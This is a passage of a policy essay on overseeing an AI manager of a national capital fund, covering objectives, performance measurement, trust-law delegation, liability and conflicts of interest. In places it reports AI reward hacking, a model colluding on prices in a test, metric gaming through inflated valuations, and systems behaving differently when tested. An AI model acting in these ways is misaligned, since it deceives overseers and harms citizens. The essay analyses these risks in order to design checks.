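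It is uncertain how much this evidence matters for real work. An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rates the evidence as consistent but weak and notes that researchers often create artificial conditions. In one study it covers, models that had practised easier forms of cheating later rewrote their own reward functions, but in fewer than 1 percent of new tests. A low rate could still matter in a large fund. An AI manager that cast 50,000 votes a year and gamed its objective in 0.5 percent of them would do so in 250 votes.

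*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between a flawed reward and an environment with loopholes, and the two need different remedies. If an AI manager overcharges citizens to increase profit, its objective is flawed and the legislature should change it. If the AI raises its measured profit by inflating the value of unlisted companies, it is exploiting a loophole, and the better remedy is to have someone else value those companies.

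### Comparing the remedies

Side constraints specify what the manager must not sacrifice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an AI makes people better off by improving its score if it leaves everything outside its objective unchanged and the objective values the included features correctly. But nobody can list everything that matters, and a manager that changed nothing else could hardly close a mine or build a railway. Minimum standards are more practical. A mandate could forbid any company to let workplace deaths rise, to sell below cost at private investors' expense or to fix prices with a rival that the fund also owns. The AI manager would probably operate close to these limits, so they would have to be acceptable as actual outcomes.

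Another approach is to let the AI learn what citizens value from surveys, votes or purchases. It could pick up preferences that no legislator thought to write down, and track how they change. What it learned would still be only an estimate, and Marklund and colleagues' results apply to learned objectives as well as written ones. Purchases reflect what people can afford, and survey answers depend on the questions asked. Learned preferences are therefore more useful as advice to a legislature than as the manager's final objective.

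Regular revision has the strongest theoretical support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an AI can keep making people better off if its objective always includes the features that matter most at the time, and if people revise that objective before the AI has changed the world much. The proof also assumes that the AI never destroys value without getting something in return. Without that assumption, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the AI off immediately. In their model, frequent revision eventually leads to the best possible result if the AI also holds everything outside its objective constant.

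A legislature that reviews the mandate once a year may be too slow, because an AI manager could reorganise several industries between reviews. The cap on how many boards it may replace in a month would also help, by keeping the changes small enough for legislators to notice and reverse. Revising the mandate also requires an AI that doesn't resist correction, which a later section discusses. But frequent changes to the mandate carry a political risk, because a government facing an election might raise the weight on consumer surplus from 1 to 1.2, make popular products free and leave its successor to deal with the losses.

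The fund could also give separate systems narrow objectives. One could seek the best price for trades, another could estimate the value of private companies, and a third could find ways for factories to cut costs. Each would have fewer ways to do harm, and overseers could check its work against a specific measure, such as the prices at which the valued companies later sell. In the pricing example, the legislature could require monopolies to charge what their products cost to make and ask an AI system only to lower that cost. If the cost fell from 2 to 1, citizens would buy nine units instead of eight, and their total gain would rise from 32 to 40.5.

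Narrow objectives don't cover everything, however. A system that only cuts costs may make the product worse, so somebody else has to measure quality. Somebody also has to decide whether the fund should build a hospital or a steelworks, and no narrow objective can settle that. For such choices, an AI manager could show legislators what each option would probably cost and who would gain or lose, and let them decide.

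## Measuring performance when the fund is the market

Once a legislature has chosen an objective, it needs a way to judge how well the manager pursues it. Public funds mostly compare their returns with a benchmark. In the first quarter of 2026 Norway's oil fund lost 1.9 percent, but IPE reported that it beat its benchmark by 0.01 percentage points. The loss therefore came from the markets that the finance ministry had chosen, and the manager did about as well as an index. Even in Norway this comparison takes decades to separate skill from luck, and it would hardly work for a fund that owned most of the economy.

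### Skill or luck

Over the 20 years to 2025, Norges Bank beat the benchmark by an average of 0.12 percentage points a year, according to Finansdepartementet. The realised tracking error, which measures how much the excess return varied, was 0.70 points. A *t*-statistic compares an average with the variation that chance could produce:

*t* = (average excess return ÷ tracking error) × √years

For Norway this is 0.12/0.70 × √20, or about 0.8. Statisticians usually want about 2 before they treat a result as more than luck. If the average and the variation stayed the same, reaching 2 would take about 136 years, which is (2 × 0.70/0.12)². The ministry's ratio of excess return to tracking error is slightly higher, at 0.20, which would shorten that to 100 years.

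Even a longer period does not clearly show skill. Døskeland and Sjuve's *Evaluating the Performance of Active Management in Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund (GPFG)* (2025) covers 27 years, over which the average of 0.27 points before costs came with a tracking error of 0.63. The formula gives a *t* of 2.2, which would just pass, but it assumes that each month's result is independent of the last. The bank's good and bad months came in clusters, with a correlation of 0.45 between one month and the next, which would cut *t* to about 1.4. The paper's test allows for the clustering and gives a p-value of 0.20, so a manager with no skill would have a one-in-five chance of an average at least this far from zero. After costs, the p-value is 0.35.

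Some of the excess return also came from taking slightly more market risk than the benchmark. When Finansdepartementet adjusts for this, the 20-year figure falls from 0.12 percentage points to 0.01. The gain in kroner depends on how it is calculated. The ministry estimates that over the 20 years active management added NOK 168 billion before costs and NOK 87 billion after costs. Including what those gains later earned in the markets raises the estimate to between NOK 248 billion and NOK 442 billion, depending on how much of the cost the ministry deducts.

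The ministry reviews the manager every four years, at the start of each parliamentary term. A manager with a true advantage of 0.12 points and Norway's tracking error would trail the benchmark in about 37 percent of four-year periods, and a manager with no advantage would do so in 50 percent. Dismissing managers after one bad term would therefore remove skilled ones about three-quarters as often as unskilled ones. An AI manager is even harder to judge because developers replace their models every few months, so a 20-year record might belong to dozens of different systems.

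Evidence of a manager's skill builds up faster for decisions the manager makes often. Døskeland and Sjuve think skill is much more likely in choosing individual securities, which involves many separate bets, than in moving money between shares and bonds, which is a single bet that can take years to settle.

### Beating a market that the fund owns

Suppose the fund owns a share *w* of the market and earns a return of *F*, while all other investors together earn *O*. The market's return is the weighted average, *wF* + (1 − *w*)*O*. Subtracting this from *F* gives the fund's excess return:

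excess return = (1 − *w*)(*F* − *O*)

As the fund grows, its own return makes up more of the benchmark, so its measured lead over other investors shrinks.

| Share of the market the fund owns | Excess return if it leads other investors by 2 points |
|---|---|
| 1.5 percent, like Norway's oil fund | 1.97 points |
| 10 percent | 1.80 points |
| 60 percent | 0.80 points |
| 95 percent | 0.10 points |

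The formula is closely related to William Sharpe's argument in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991). All investors together own the market, so together they earn the market's return. Those who try to beat the market must match it on average before costs and trail it after costs. There are small exceptions, because index funds have to trade when the index changes and other investors can profit from those trades. A small fund may still beat the average, but the return of a fund with 95 percent of the market makes up nearly all of that average.

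Overseers could easily correct the shrinkage by dividing the excess return by 1 − *w*. The tracking error shrinks in the same proportion, so *t* would stay the same. But the corrected figure would compare the fund with the investors who own the other 5 percent. If those investors had put most of their money into one copper mining company, whether the AI manager looked skilled might depend on the price of copper.

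The comparison also does not measure the manager's work as an owner. Suppose an AI manager appoints better directors throughout the economy, and companies return 7 percent instead of 5. The other investors own the same companies, so they earn 7 percent too, and the fund's excess return is zero. It would also be zero if bad directors had cut everyone's return to 3 percent.

In a passage reprinted in Wealth Teams' *From the Archives*, Sharpe wrote that a benchmark should be "a feasible alternative identified in advance". A national capital fund could easily identify an index in advance, but it could sell so little that a very different portfolio would rarely be feasible.

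### When the fund sets the prices

If overseers judged the fund by its total return instead of against the benchmark, they would usually be measuring mostly changes in prices. Norway's oil fund made NOK 2,362 billion in 2025, while dividends, interest, rent and other income came to NOK 439 billion, less than a fifth as much. Norway can trust the prices because millions of other investors set them.

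A national capital fund could move the share prices used to measure its performance. Suppose it owns 95 million of a company's 100 million shares, and the price is $50. It buys another half a million, and because so few are for sale, the price rises to $55. The purchase costs about $26 million, but the reported value of the original 95 million shares rises by $475 million. The fund could not collect that gain by selling. An AI manager rewarded for total return might learn to do this without intending to deceive.

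Reported returns are easier to inflate with private companies. A business that is expected to pay $100 million a year forever is worth $1.25 billion at a discount rate of 8 percent and $1.43 billion at 7 percent. A manager that chose the rate could therefore report a 14 percent gain by lowering it one percentage point, even if the expected payments had not changed.

Prices would also carry less information. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that investors study companies only if they can profit from what they learn, so prices can never reflect all available information. Døskeland and Sjuve cite research finding that when index funds own more of a company, its share price reflects less of the news before the company reports its profits. A national capital fund that seldom traded would have a similar effect on a much larger scale, since outside analysts could profit from only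 the few shares it didn't own.

The Bank of Japan's share purchases show how a public buyer can make its own returns a poor measure of its performance. The bank began buying funds of Japanese shares in 2010, partly to lower the extra return that investors demand for holding shares, which means raising share prices. A rise in the value of its portfolio was therefore not evidence that it had chosen well. Selling the holdings is also slow. In September 2025 the bank announced that it would sell about 330 billion yen of them a year, measured at purchase price. At that pace, selling everything would take more than a century.

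Folketrygdfondet, which invests a smaller public fund in Norway and the other Nordic countries, is a milder case. The fund was worth NOK 417 billion at the end of 2025 and has beaten its benchmark by an average of 0.99 percentage points a year since 2007, far more than the oil fund. In the first half of 2026 it fell 0.19 points short of the benchmark. Its chief executive, Kjetil Houg, told European Pensions that large movements among the biggest companies had caused significant fluctuations, a common problem in a small market. But other investors still set most of the prices, so the benchmark remains useful.

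Profits can also mislead when a fund's companies buy from one another, as Samruk-Kazyna's do. If one company overpays another, the seller's profit rises, but the country is no richer.

### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Economists argued about a more extreme version of this problem in the socialist calculation debate, which ran from the 1920s to the 1940s. Ludwig von Mises's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) considers a state that owns all factories and machines but lets people buy consumer goods with money. Since nobody trades the machines, they have no meaningful prices. Planners might know how much steel and labour each of two power stations needed, but they couldn't tell which was cheaper.

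Lange answered that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error, raising them during shortages and cutting them during surpluses. Hayek replied in 1945 that the board would never have the information it needed. People know things about their own work that they can't easily explain, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and these facts change before anyone can report them. Prices let others act on such knowledge without having it themselves.

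A national capital fund would be less extreme than the economy Mises described, because its companies could still buy steel and hire workers in markets. But there would be little trade in the companies themselves, and a market economy prices most of its capital through such trade.

The AI manager could follow Lange's method by charging companies interest for capital and raising the rate whenever they asked for more in total than the fund had. But each company's request would depend on its directors' forecasts, and directors who wanted a new factory would have a reason to inflate them.

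The loss of these prices matters even if the manager makes excellent decisions. A parliamentary committee that knows nothing about steel can see that a steelmaker's shares have halved and ask why. Without independent share prices, it would need its own experts to notice the problem.

### Does AI change the argument?

The best-developed case that it does comes from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can own, and that it lets a headquarters process much more of it. In their model, a headquarters could coordinate *N* local units but can process only *K* of them. Coordination multiplies the value of a local manager's effort by *λ*, and *α* is the fraction of the uncoordinated value that the local manager could realise alone. If the units are alike, central ownership produces more whenever

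*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten units and an *α* of 0.2, *λ* has to be above about 2.5 if the headquarters can process five units, but only about 1.24 if it can process all ten. Their practical examples include Walmart, which linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and let central managers decide what each shop would stock. They accept that local decisions may still be better during turbulence or innovation, and in rare situations with little data.

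The model explains who should make decisions, but it assumes that the parties can see and divide what they have produced. Overseers of a national capital fund couldn't assume that. Walmart can tell whether its central system works because rival shops sell the same goods and customers can leave. If one fund owned Walmart and all its rivals, part of that test would disappear. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, similarly argues that AI planning works best inside a competitive economy and warns that people would misreport information and game the measures.

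There is less disagreement about routine production. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, suggests that machine learning can forecast demand where consumption changes slowly. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli (2024) argues that abolishing the market also removes entrepreneurs, whose initiative no AI planner could reproduce. Both could be right, since an AI that forecasts electricity demand well may still poorly judge a product nobody has sold before.

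*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two kinds of market in the same 15 simulated economies. The planner did best in all of them, with an average welfare loss of about 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the better market. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner. The planner used a table of what each industry needs from the others, while the firms did not. There were also only 140 firms for 150 industries, and in a typical case 41 percent of the industries had no firm. The researcher could also measure everyone's welfare exactly, which a real overseer could never do.

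AI may well weaken Hayek's argument that a central manager can't know enough to make good decisions. It does much less to replace prices as a check on those decisions, because an AI manager would also produce most of the figures used to judge them.

### Other ways to judge the manager

The fund could report how much cash its companies pay out after replacing worn-out equipment, since cash is harder to invent than a valuation. But companies could also raise this figure by borrowing, or by using the tricks that can prop up a dividend, such as overcharging customers.

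Productivity is a better measure in one respect, because higher prices don't raise it if statisticians count physical output instead of revenue. The usual method subtracts the weighted growth of inputs from the growth of output. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 1.5 percent, with a weight of one third on capital and two thirds on hours. Productivity then grew by 3 − 1 − 1, or 1 percent. The manager could still improve the figure by letting quality fall. A hospital that sends patients home too early, for example, treats more of them with the same staff. A statistics office outside the fund should therefore collect the data and decide how to adjust for quality.

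The fund can be compared with foreign companies that it doesn't own, but the result depends heavily on how the comparison is adjusted. Finansdepartementet reports that the unlisted property of Norway's oil fund returned 3.8 percent a year from 2015 to 2024, 2.0 percentage points less than a global property index. After an adjustment for the countries and types of property that Norges Bank had chosen, the gap was 1.1 points. Both figures are legitimate, but the second leaves out the effect of those choices. An AI manager that chose which foreign companies it was compared with could excuse most of its mistakes in this way.

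The law could also reserve perhaps 10 percent of every company for outside investors and forbid the fund to trade in those shares. People with their own money at stake would then set the price. However, they would be valuing a small holding with no control, so the price would depend on how generously the manager treated them, and the manager could raise dividends shortly before a review to lift the price. Outside investors would also welcome monopoly pricing, since most of the cost would fall on other people, so a rising share price could mean that the fund was treating citizens badly.

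Forecasts allow a more direct test. Before each important decision, the AI manager would state the probability of a specific result, such as a factory covering its costs within five years. Overseers could grade each forecast with the Brier score, (*p* − *r*)², where *p* is the stated probability, *r* is 1 if the result happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A manager that estimates the probability at 70 percent can expect a score of 0.21 if it reports that figure, but 0.25 if it reports 90 percent. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because reporting the true estimate gives the best expected score. The rule encourages an AI to forecast honestly only if developers train or select the system on its scores.

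A manager that makes thousands of forecasts a year would build a record much faster than one judged on annual returns. It could cheat by forecasting mostly easy things, so overseers should choose the questions and compare its scores with those of a simple statistical forecast. A harder problem is that the manager controls the companies and can make its forecasts come true, for example by refusing money to a factory it predicted would fail. Forecasts about rejected options also can't be scored. When two options look about equally good, the fund could choose between them by lottery, which would give overseers some evidence about choices the manager might otherwise always avoid.

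Comparing rival managers would provide the best evidence on ownership. Norway already uses its own staff and outside firms to choose securities, and the outside firms contributed more to excess return between 2013 and 2025. But Norges Bank mostly gives them emerging markets and small companies, where it expects local knowledge to help, so the difference may reflect the markets rather than the managers, a problem that random assignment would remove.

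Suppose a fund divides 4,000 companies at random between two AI managers, and a typical company's annual result varies by 30 percentage points for reasons unrelated to its manager. The difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of 0.30 × √(2/2,000), or about 0.95 points. If one manager were truly better by 1 point a year, *t* would reach 2 in under four years, compared with a century or more for Norway's benchmark.

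But companies affect one another. A manager could improve its own results by having its suppliers overcharge the rival's factories, or the two managers could agree to keep prices high, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with its competitors in the vending-machine test. Assigning whole industries to each manager would reduce these problems but give much weaker evidence. With 100 industries whose results vary by 15 points, the standard error would be 3 points and the wait would be 36 years. Two managers built on the same model might also share faults and get equally good scores. The fund should therefore use models from different developers, and perhaps leave some companies to human managers.

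Some decisions take so long to produce results that overseers can only judge them afterwards. Reviewers could draw a random sample of decisions from ten years ago and compare the reasons and forecasts recorded at the time with what happened. An AI manager could prepare for such a review by recording vague reasons that fit any outcome, so the fund would have to require specific ones before it released any money. Reviewers would also need data from a source other than the manager. Most of the data Døskeland and Sjuve used came from Norges Bank's own investment arm.

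The sample should include proposals that the manager rejected. For a new firm, reviewers could find out whether the founder raised money elsewhere and how the business did, but only if other investors remained to finance it.

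## What the law allows a fiduciary to delegate

A board may need decades to learn whether its manager is skilled, but it has to answer for the appointment long before then. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must by law manage other people's property with care and loyalty. American law once largely forbade trustees to let anyone else choose their investments, but now allows it if they select, instruct and monitor the agent carefully. These rules fit an AI manager awkwardly because they assume the agent is a person or company that a court can hold responsible.

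A national capital fund might not legally be a trust. Norway's oil fund is a government deposit at the central bank, while Alaska's fund has to follow a version of trust law's investment standard. But a legislature that wanted an AI manager would need rules on delegation, and it could borrow them from trust law, where they have developed over a long time.

### From a near-ban to permission

The American Law Institute summarises trust law for judges in its Restatements of Trusts. Under the 1959 edition, trustees could ask an adviser about investments but had to judge each recommendation for themselves. Langbein's *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law* (1994) cites a 1927 case in which a Washington court held that a trustee who delegated was liable for any loss, even if nobody could show that the delegation had caused it.

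Langbein, who was drafting a replacement for the rule against delegation, identified two of its purposes. It was meant to stop trustees from quitting without a court's permission by giving the whole job to somebody else, and from charging for their work and then using the trust's money to pay an outsider to do it. He thought the first purpose justified a ban on total delegation, but neither justified a ban on delegating investment alone. Trusts had once held mostly family land, which needed little management, but a portfolio of shares needed skills that few trustees had.

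Trustees hired advisers and followed their recommendations while formally making the decisions themselves. If an investment went wrong, the court had to ask whether the trustee had exercised independent judgment. Langbein thought it more useful to ask whether the trustee had chosen and supervised the adviser well. By the same reasoning, an official who signs whatever an AI system recommends has delegated the decision, even if the paperwork records it as the official's own.

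Congress dropped the ban for workplace pension funds in 1974. The Restatement followed in 1992, and its rule is now section 80 of the third edition. Most states have since adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law from 1994. Section 9 of that act, which appears in the Colorado Revised Statutes as *Delegation of investment and management functions* (1995), lets trustees delegate anything that a prudent trustee of comparable skills could. They must use reasonable care, skill and caution in:

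1. selecting the agent;
2. setting the scope and terms of the delegation to suit the trust's purposes;
3. reviewing the agent's performance, and its compliance with those terms, from time to time.

A trustee who does all this isn't liable for the agent's decisions. The agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care instead.

Section 80 applies the same standard of prudence to the decision whether to delegate at all. A trustee can therefore breach that standard by refusing to delegate, for example by picking shares without knowing how.

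England and Wales have more formal requirements. Under the *Trustee Act 2000*, trustees who delegate investment must first write a policy statement on how the agent should invest, and the agent must agree in writing to follow it. Section 22 requires trustees to keep the arrangement under review and to intervene if they see a need. The *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* list functions that trustees of a private trust cannot delegate, including decisions about distributing the trust's assets and about whether payments come out of capital or income. A national capital fund could divide responsibilities in a similar way, with an AI manager investing the money and the legislature deciding how much to pay out and how much to keep for future citizens.

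### An AI manager and the three duties

The duty of selecting an agent is the hardest to apply to an AI system. The Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2019) directs trustees to check an agent's experience, past performance, professional licences and insurance against mistakes. A new model has hardly any past performance, and no licence or insurance of its own. The company that runs it might have all of these, but its record would come mostly from older models.

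The policy statement is easier, since it is much like a mandate. But a human manager who signs a mandate promises to follow it and can be sued for breaking that promise, while the same words in an AI system's prompt are only an instruction. English trustees may let an agent appoint a substitute only when this is reasonably necessary. Replacing an AI model every few months is similar to appointing a substitute, so the fund's contract should require the supplier to get the board's consent to each new version.

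The board would have to judge the AI manager less on returns, which take too long to become informative, and more on compliance. It could check whether the AI manager stayed within its limits and examine a sample of its decisions in detail. If the board let the AI manager invest, vote and review its own work, it would leave itself very little to do and come close to the total delegation that trust law still forbids.

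### Who pays for a bad decision?

In law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts on somebody else's behalf. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. English lawyers reached much the same position in a non-binding statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that responsibility has to fall on people or companies.

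Suppose a fund's AI manager, run by an outside supplier, invests $2 billion in a battery factory but overlooks a clause that lets the factory's only customer cancel its order. The customer cancels, and the fund loses $1.5 billion.

| Legal reading | Who made the decision | When the board is liable | Who else may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is an agent, which current law doesn't allow | The AI | If it chose, instructed or reviewed the AI carelessly | The AI, up to the value of any money or insurance it has |
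| The AI is the board's tool | The board | If it acted imprudently, for example by not having anyone read the contract | The supplier, if it broke its contract or was negligent |
| The supplier is the agent, and the AI is the supplier's tool | The supplier | If it chose, instructed or reviewed the supplier carelessly | The supplier, if it used the AI carelessly |

Nobody is liable just because the investment failed. If everyone took reasonable care, the fund bears the loss under all three readings.

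The choice between these readings matters most to the board. Section 9 protects a board that performed its three duties, but only if the AI is an agent. If the AI is a tool, the board has delegated nothing and has to defend the purchase as its own. A court might accept that testing the AI thoroughly and checking a sample of its work was prudent, in which case both readings would lead to much the same result. But it might also expect a person to read the main contract before the fund spends $2 billion.

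The third reading is the most practical under current law because the supplier can owe duties and be sued, though its contract may exclude or limit that liability. Software companies often limit their liability to about a year's fees, so a supplier that charged $50 million a year might owe only $50 million of the $1.5 billion. Under the official comment on section 9, a trustee can't prudently sign a contract that leaves the trust without a remedy for reckless mismanagement, which gives the board a reason to refuse the harshest terms.

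Even unlimited liability would help a national capital fund less than it helps an ordinary trust, because the fund would probably own much of the supplier. If it owned 60 percent and won $1.5 billion in damages, its shares in the supplier would lose about $900 million, leaving a net gain of $600 million. If it owned 95 percent, it would gain only $75 million. Insurance has the same problem if the fund owns the insurers. Liability couldn't fully compensate citizens, but it could still encourage suppliers to be careful, particularly if their executives lost pay or their jobs.

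The taskforce's statement gives some idea of how English courts would divide liability. The more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. It also reports that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. Like section 80, liability for failing to use AI could eventually put pressure on boards to delegate. If AI managers became normal, a board that kept human ones might have to justify that choice after a bad year.

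### Directors have to be people

The Delaware Code, which governs many of the largest American companies, requires every director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being. An AI system therefore can't join their boards, although it can advise them.

Directors who take an AI system's advice may have less protection than they expect. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) explains that Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees, board committees and outside experts. California law lists similar sources, and JD Supra raises the question of whether these include a report written by AI. The obvious workaround is for an officer to check the AI's report and present it as the officer's own, so that directors are relying on a person. But if the officer hadn't really checked it, the directors' protection would rest on a formality.

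Kazakhstan has the same rule as Delaware. Samruk-Kazyna defended SKAI's board seat to an association of minority shareholders by citing the special law on the fund, under which the government elects the board. Ospanov replies that that provision establishes who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. Kazakh directors also may not delegate their functions, so an employee who signs a ballot for SKAI could create a second legal problem.

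Ospanov advises investors to ask for written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision that SKAI took part in. The risk of cancellation seems modest at the fund itself. Under the company law he describes, only a shareholder or a director who was absent or voted against the decision can challenge it, and the fund's sole shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI.

Rules like Delaware's would leave a large gap for a national capital fund because they restrict who may be a director but not how a shareholder decides to vote. An AI manager that voted 60 percent of a company's shares could choose the whole board without sitting on it. A legislature that wanted people to control companies would therefore also need a rule about the fund's votes.

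### Could an AI system owe duties itself?

Some American legal scholars want companies to be free to appoint AI directors alongside human ones. They see the rule that directors must be natural persons as an outdated limit on how companies organise themselves, and they expect AI to become very good at complex decisions based on data. Some jurisdictions let one company serve as a director of another, which is a partial precedent. But a company, unlike an AI system, has assets to lose and people behind it whom a court can question.

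In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, considered whether AI systems should have legal personality. This status allows its holder to own property, make contracts and be sued, and the law has extended it to companies, Indian temples and a New Zealand river. The main reason to extend it to AI systems is to fill what the Commission calls liability gaps, where a system causes harm and no person or company is responsible.

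One of the Commission's examples could easily arise in finance. A company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements bring in more money. No employee reads the messages. It is a crime to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly, but the company didn't know about the statements. If the risk had seemed remote, the company may not have been reckless either, so possibly nobody has committed an offence. The Commission adds that this wouldn't necessarily be a flaw in the law, which already leaves some harm without anyone to blame.

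The weakest argument for giving AI systems legal personality is that liability might also give them a reason to behave safely. A fine, like a bonus or the threat of dismissal, would influence an AI system only if its developers had trained it to care. The objections are more convincing. Developers could use the AI system as a shield against claims, and somebody would have to give it enough assets to pay for its mistakes. For a national capital fund, those assets would presumably be public money, so citizens would be compensated with their own money.

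The Commission made no proposal on legal personality and doubted that any existing system was advanced enough for it. Its next reforms, proposed in *Product liability*, a consultation that opened in October 2026, would make it easier to sue the companies that make AI. AI systems would count as products, and courts could presume a defect where proof is exceptionally difficult, though the maker could then try to show there was none. This would help people injured by an AI system but not a fund that lost money on a factory, because the regime compensates for injuries and property damage rather than bad investments.

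### Public powers

A fund created by statute has only the powers that the statute gives it. An official who holds a statutory power generally can't delegate it without permission, and most such statutes predate modern AI. The Law Commission wrote in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) that nobody has settled whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. It called the need for a coherent framework arguably the most significant current challenge in public law. Work on it was under way by April 2026, according to the Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026).

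In 2018 an Australian appeal court considered a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to waive interest on a man's debt. The court held that the letter wasn't a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. By that reasoning, an AI manager's vote to replace a company's directors might have no legal effect. Australia's social security law avoids this problem by treating a program's decision as the decision of the official who arranged for its use. A national capital fund's statute could do the same, but an official would then be answerable for thousands of decisions that nobody had read.

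Keeping a person in charge doesn't remove every legal problem. English public bodies have to consider each case on its merits and may not tie themselves to a fixed policy. The Law Commission worries that officials who habitually follow an AI system will break this rule. Courts also check whether officials considered the right factors, which is difficult if the main reasons for a decision are inside a model.

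The United States also limits the delegation of government power to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set working conditions for their competitors. In 2025 it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy programme because a federal agency kept the final say. Using a private supplier's AI manager would be fairly safe from legal challenge if the AI only made recommendations, but less so if it acted alone.

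The limit may not apply to investing. Public pension funds already pay private firms to choose shares for them, and courts may see this as ordinary commerce rather than government. That view is reasonable for a fund that owns 1 percent of each company. It is much less convincing for a fund that chooses the directors of most companies in the country, since its votes could affect people's lives as much as many regulations do.

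### Loyalty without personal wealth

A fiduciary must also be loyal, which mainly means not using the position for private gain. The best-known case against a robo-adviser suggests that an AI system can have conflicts of interest even though it has no money of its own.

Charles Schwab, an American brokerage, launched its robo-adviser in 2015 without an advisory fee. The software kept between 6 and 29.4 percent of customers' money in cash. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022) explains that this cash went to Schwab's own bank, where it earned money for the company. Schwab told customers that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount, but Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) reports that, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Schwab set it to make up for the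 missing fee.

Keeping part of a customer's portfolio in cash instead of charging a fee can cost the customer more than the fee would. If other investments return 6 percent and cash returns 1 percent, keeping 20 percent in cash costs the customer one percentage point a year, about four times a typical robo-adviser's fee. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that Schwab's own analysis had found customers would earn less in most market conditions because of the cash. Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million. According to LexBlog, the total included a $135 million penalty, almost $46 million of returned profits and more than $5 million in interest, and Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings.

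The software followed the rules Schwab had set, so an inspector who checked only for that would have found nothing wrong. The conflict of interest lay with the people who chose the cash level.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive technology with investors. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise any effect of the technology that put their interests ahead of investors', and disclosure would not have been enough. Critics objected that the rule's definition of technology could cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Advisers still have a duty of loyalty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, but they can often meet it by explaining a conflict and getting the client's informed consent.

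The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, is closer to what the SEC had proposed. Firms must take all appropriate steps to prevent or manage conflicts, and may rely on disclosure only as a last resort. In 2024 the EU's markets regulator added that a firm's management remains responsible for its decisions whether people or AI tools make them. A national capital fund would need rules at least as strict, because citizens couldn't take their money elsewhere after reading a disclosure.

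For an AI manager, a conflict of interest is anything that systematically biases its decisions in favour of someone other than the citizens. The bias could come from its instructions, its training, the options it is shown or the score that its developers reward. That score may affect an AI system much as a bonus affects a person. The traditional remedy is to make a disloyal fiduciary hand over the profit. The AI has no profit to hand over, so overseers would have to find the bias before it did much damage.

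The board could test an AI manager for bias by giving it pairs of proposals that are identical except for who benefits. If it approved a $500 million data centre for its own developer more often than the same one for a rival, the board would have evidence of bias even without knowing the cause. The pairs would have to look like real work, since a system that recognised the test might behave better than usual.

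The fund itself would also have divided loyalties. In Delaware, a shareholder who controls a company owes a duty of loyalty to the other shareholders. In the earlier pricing example, charging citizens only what the product costs to make eliminates the monopoly's profit of 16, so private investors who own 10 percent would lose 1.6. They could argue that the fund had used its control to benefit its own owners at their expense. To let an AI manager price at cost, the legislature would have to change the duty of loyalty for the fund's companies, and probably compensate the private investors or buy them out.

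## Whether an AI manager's reasons can be understood

A board that delegates to an AI manager has to review the manager's work, and it can hardly do that without some account of why the manager acted as it did. AI systems can give several kinds of account, so overseers who ask only for "an explanation" may get an answer to a question they didn't have in mind.

Take the railway equipment company again, and suppose the AI manager has voted out all nine directors. Overseers might want any of these:

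- **A record** of what it did, including which version of the model ran, which documents it received, and how and when it voted.
- **A forecast** of what it would do in other circumstances, such as whether it would have kept the directors if profits had fallen for one year instead of three.
- **The actual cause** of the vote. This may have been the fall in profits, but it may also have been a hostile newspaper article near the top of the prompt.
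- **A justification** that the directors can contest. If the AI manager blames them for the lower profits, they could reply that steel prices rose and every rival suffered too.

An overseer can have one of these without the others. A complete record may not show what caused a decision, and a vote may have a sound justification that played no part in causing it. The directors mostly need a justification, so they can try to rebut it. A board deciding whether to keep the AI manager has more use for a forecast. The record is the easiest to get because ordinary software can keep one, but it has to distinguish real decisions from failures. Qu and Chen's software logged 17 broken responses as decisions to hold.

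### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a program's prediction about a company, such as its expected return, among the numbers the program used. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint project among the people who worked on it.

Suppose a program predicts a return of 4 percent for an average company and 10 percent for a heat pump maker with fast-growing orders and low debt, so the fund invests in the heat pump maker. One way to explain the extra 6 points is to hide the company's order growth and debt from the program, then reveal them one at a time.

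| What the program knows | Predicted return |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 4 percent |
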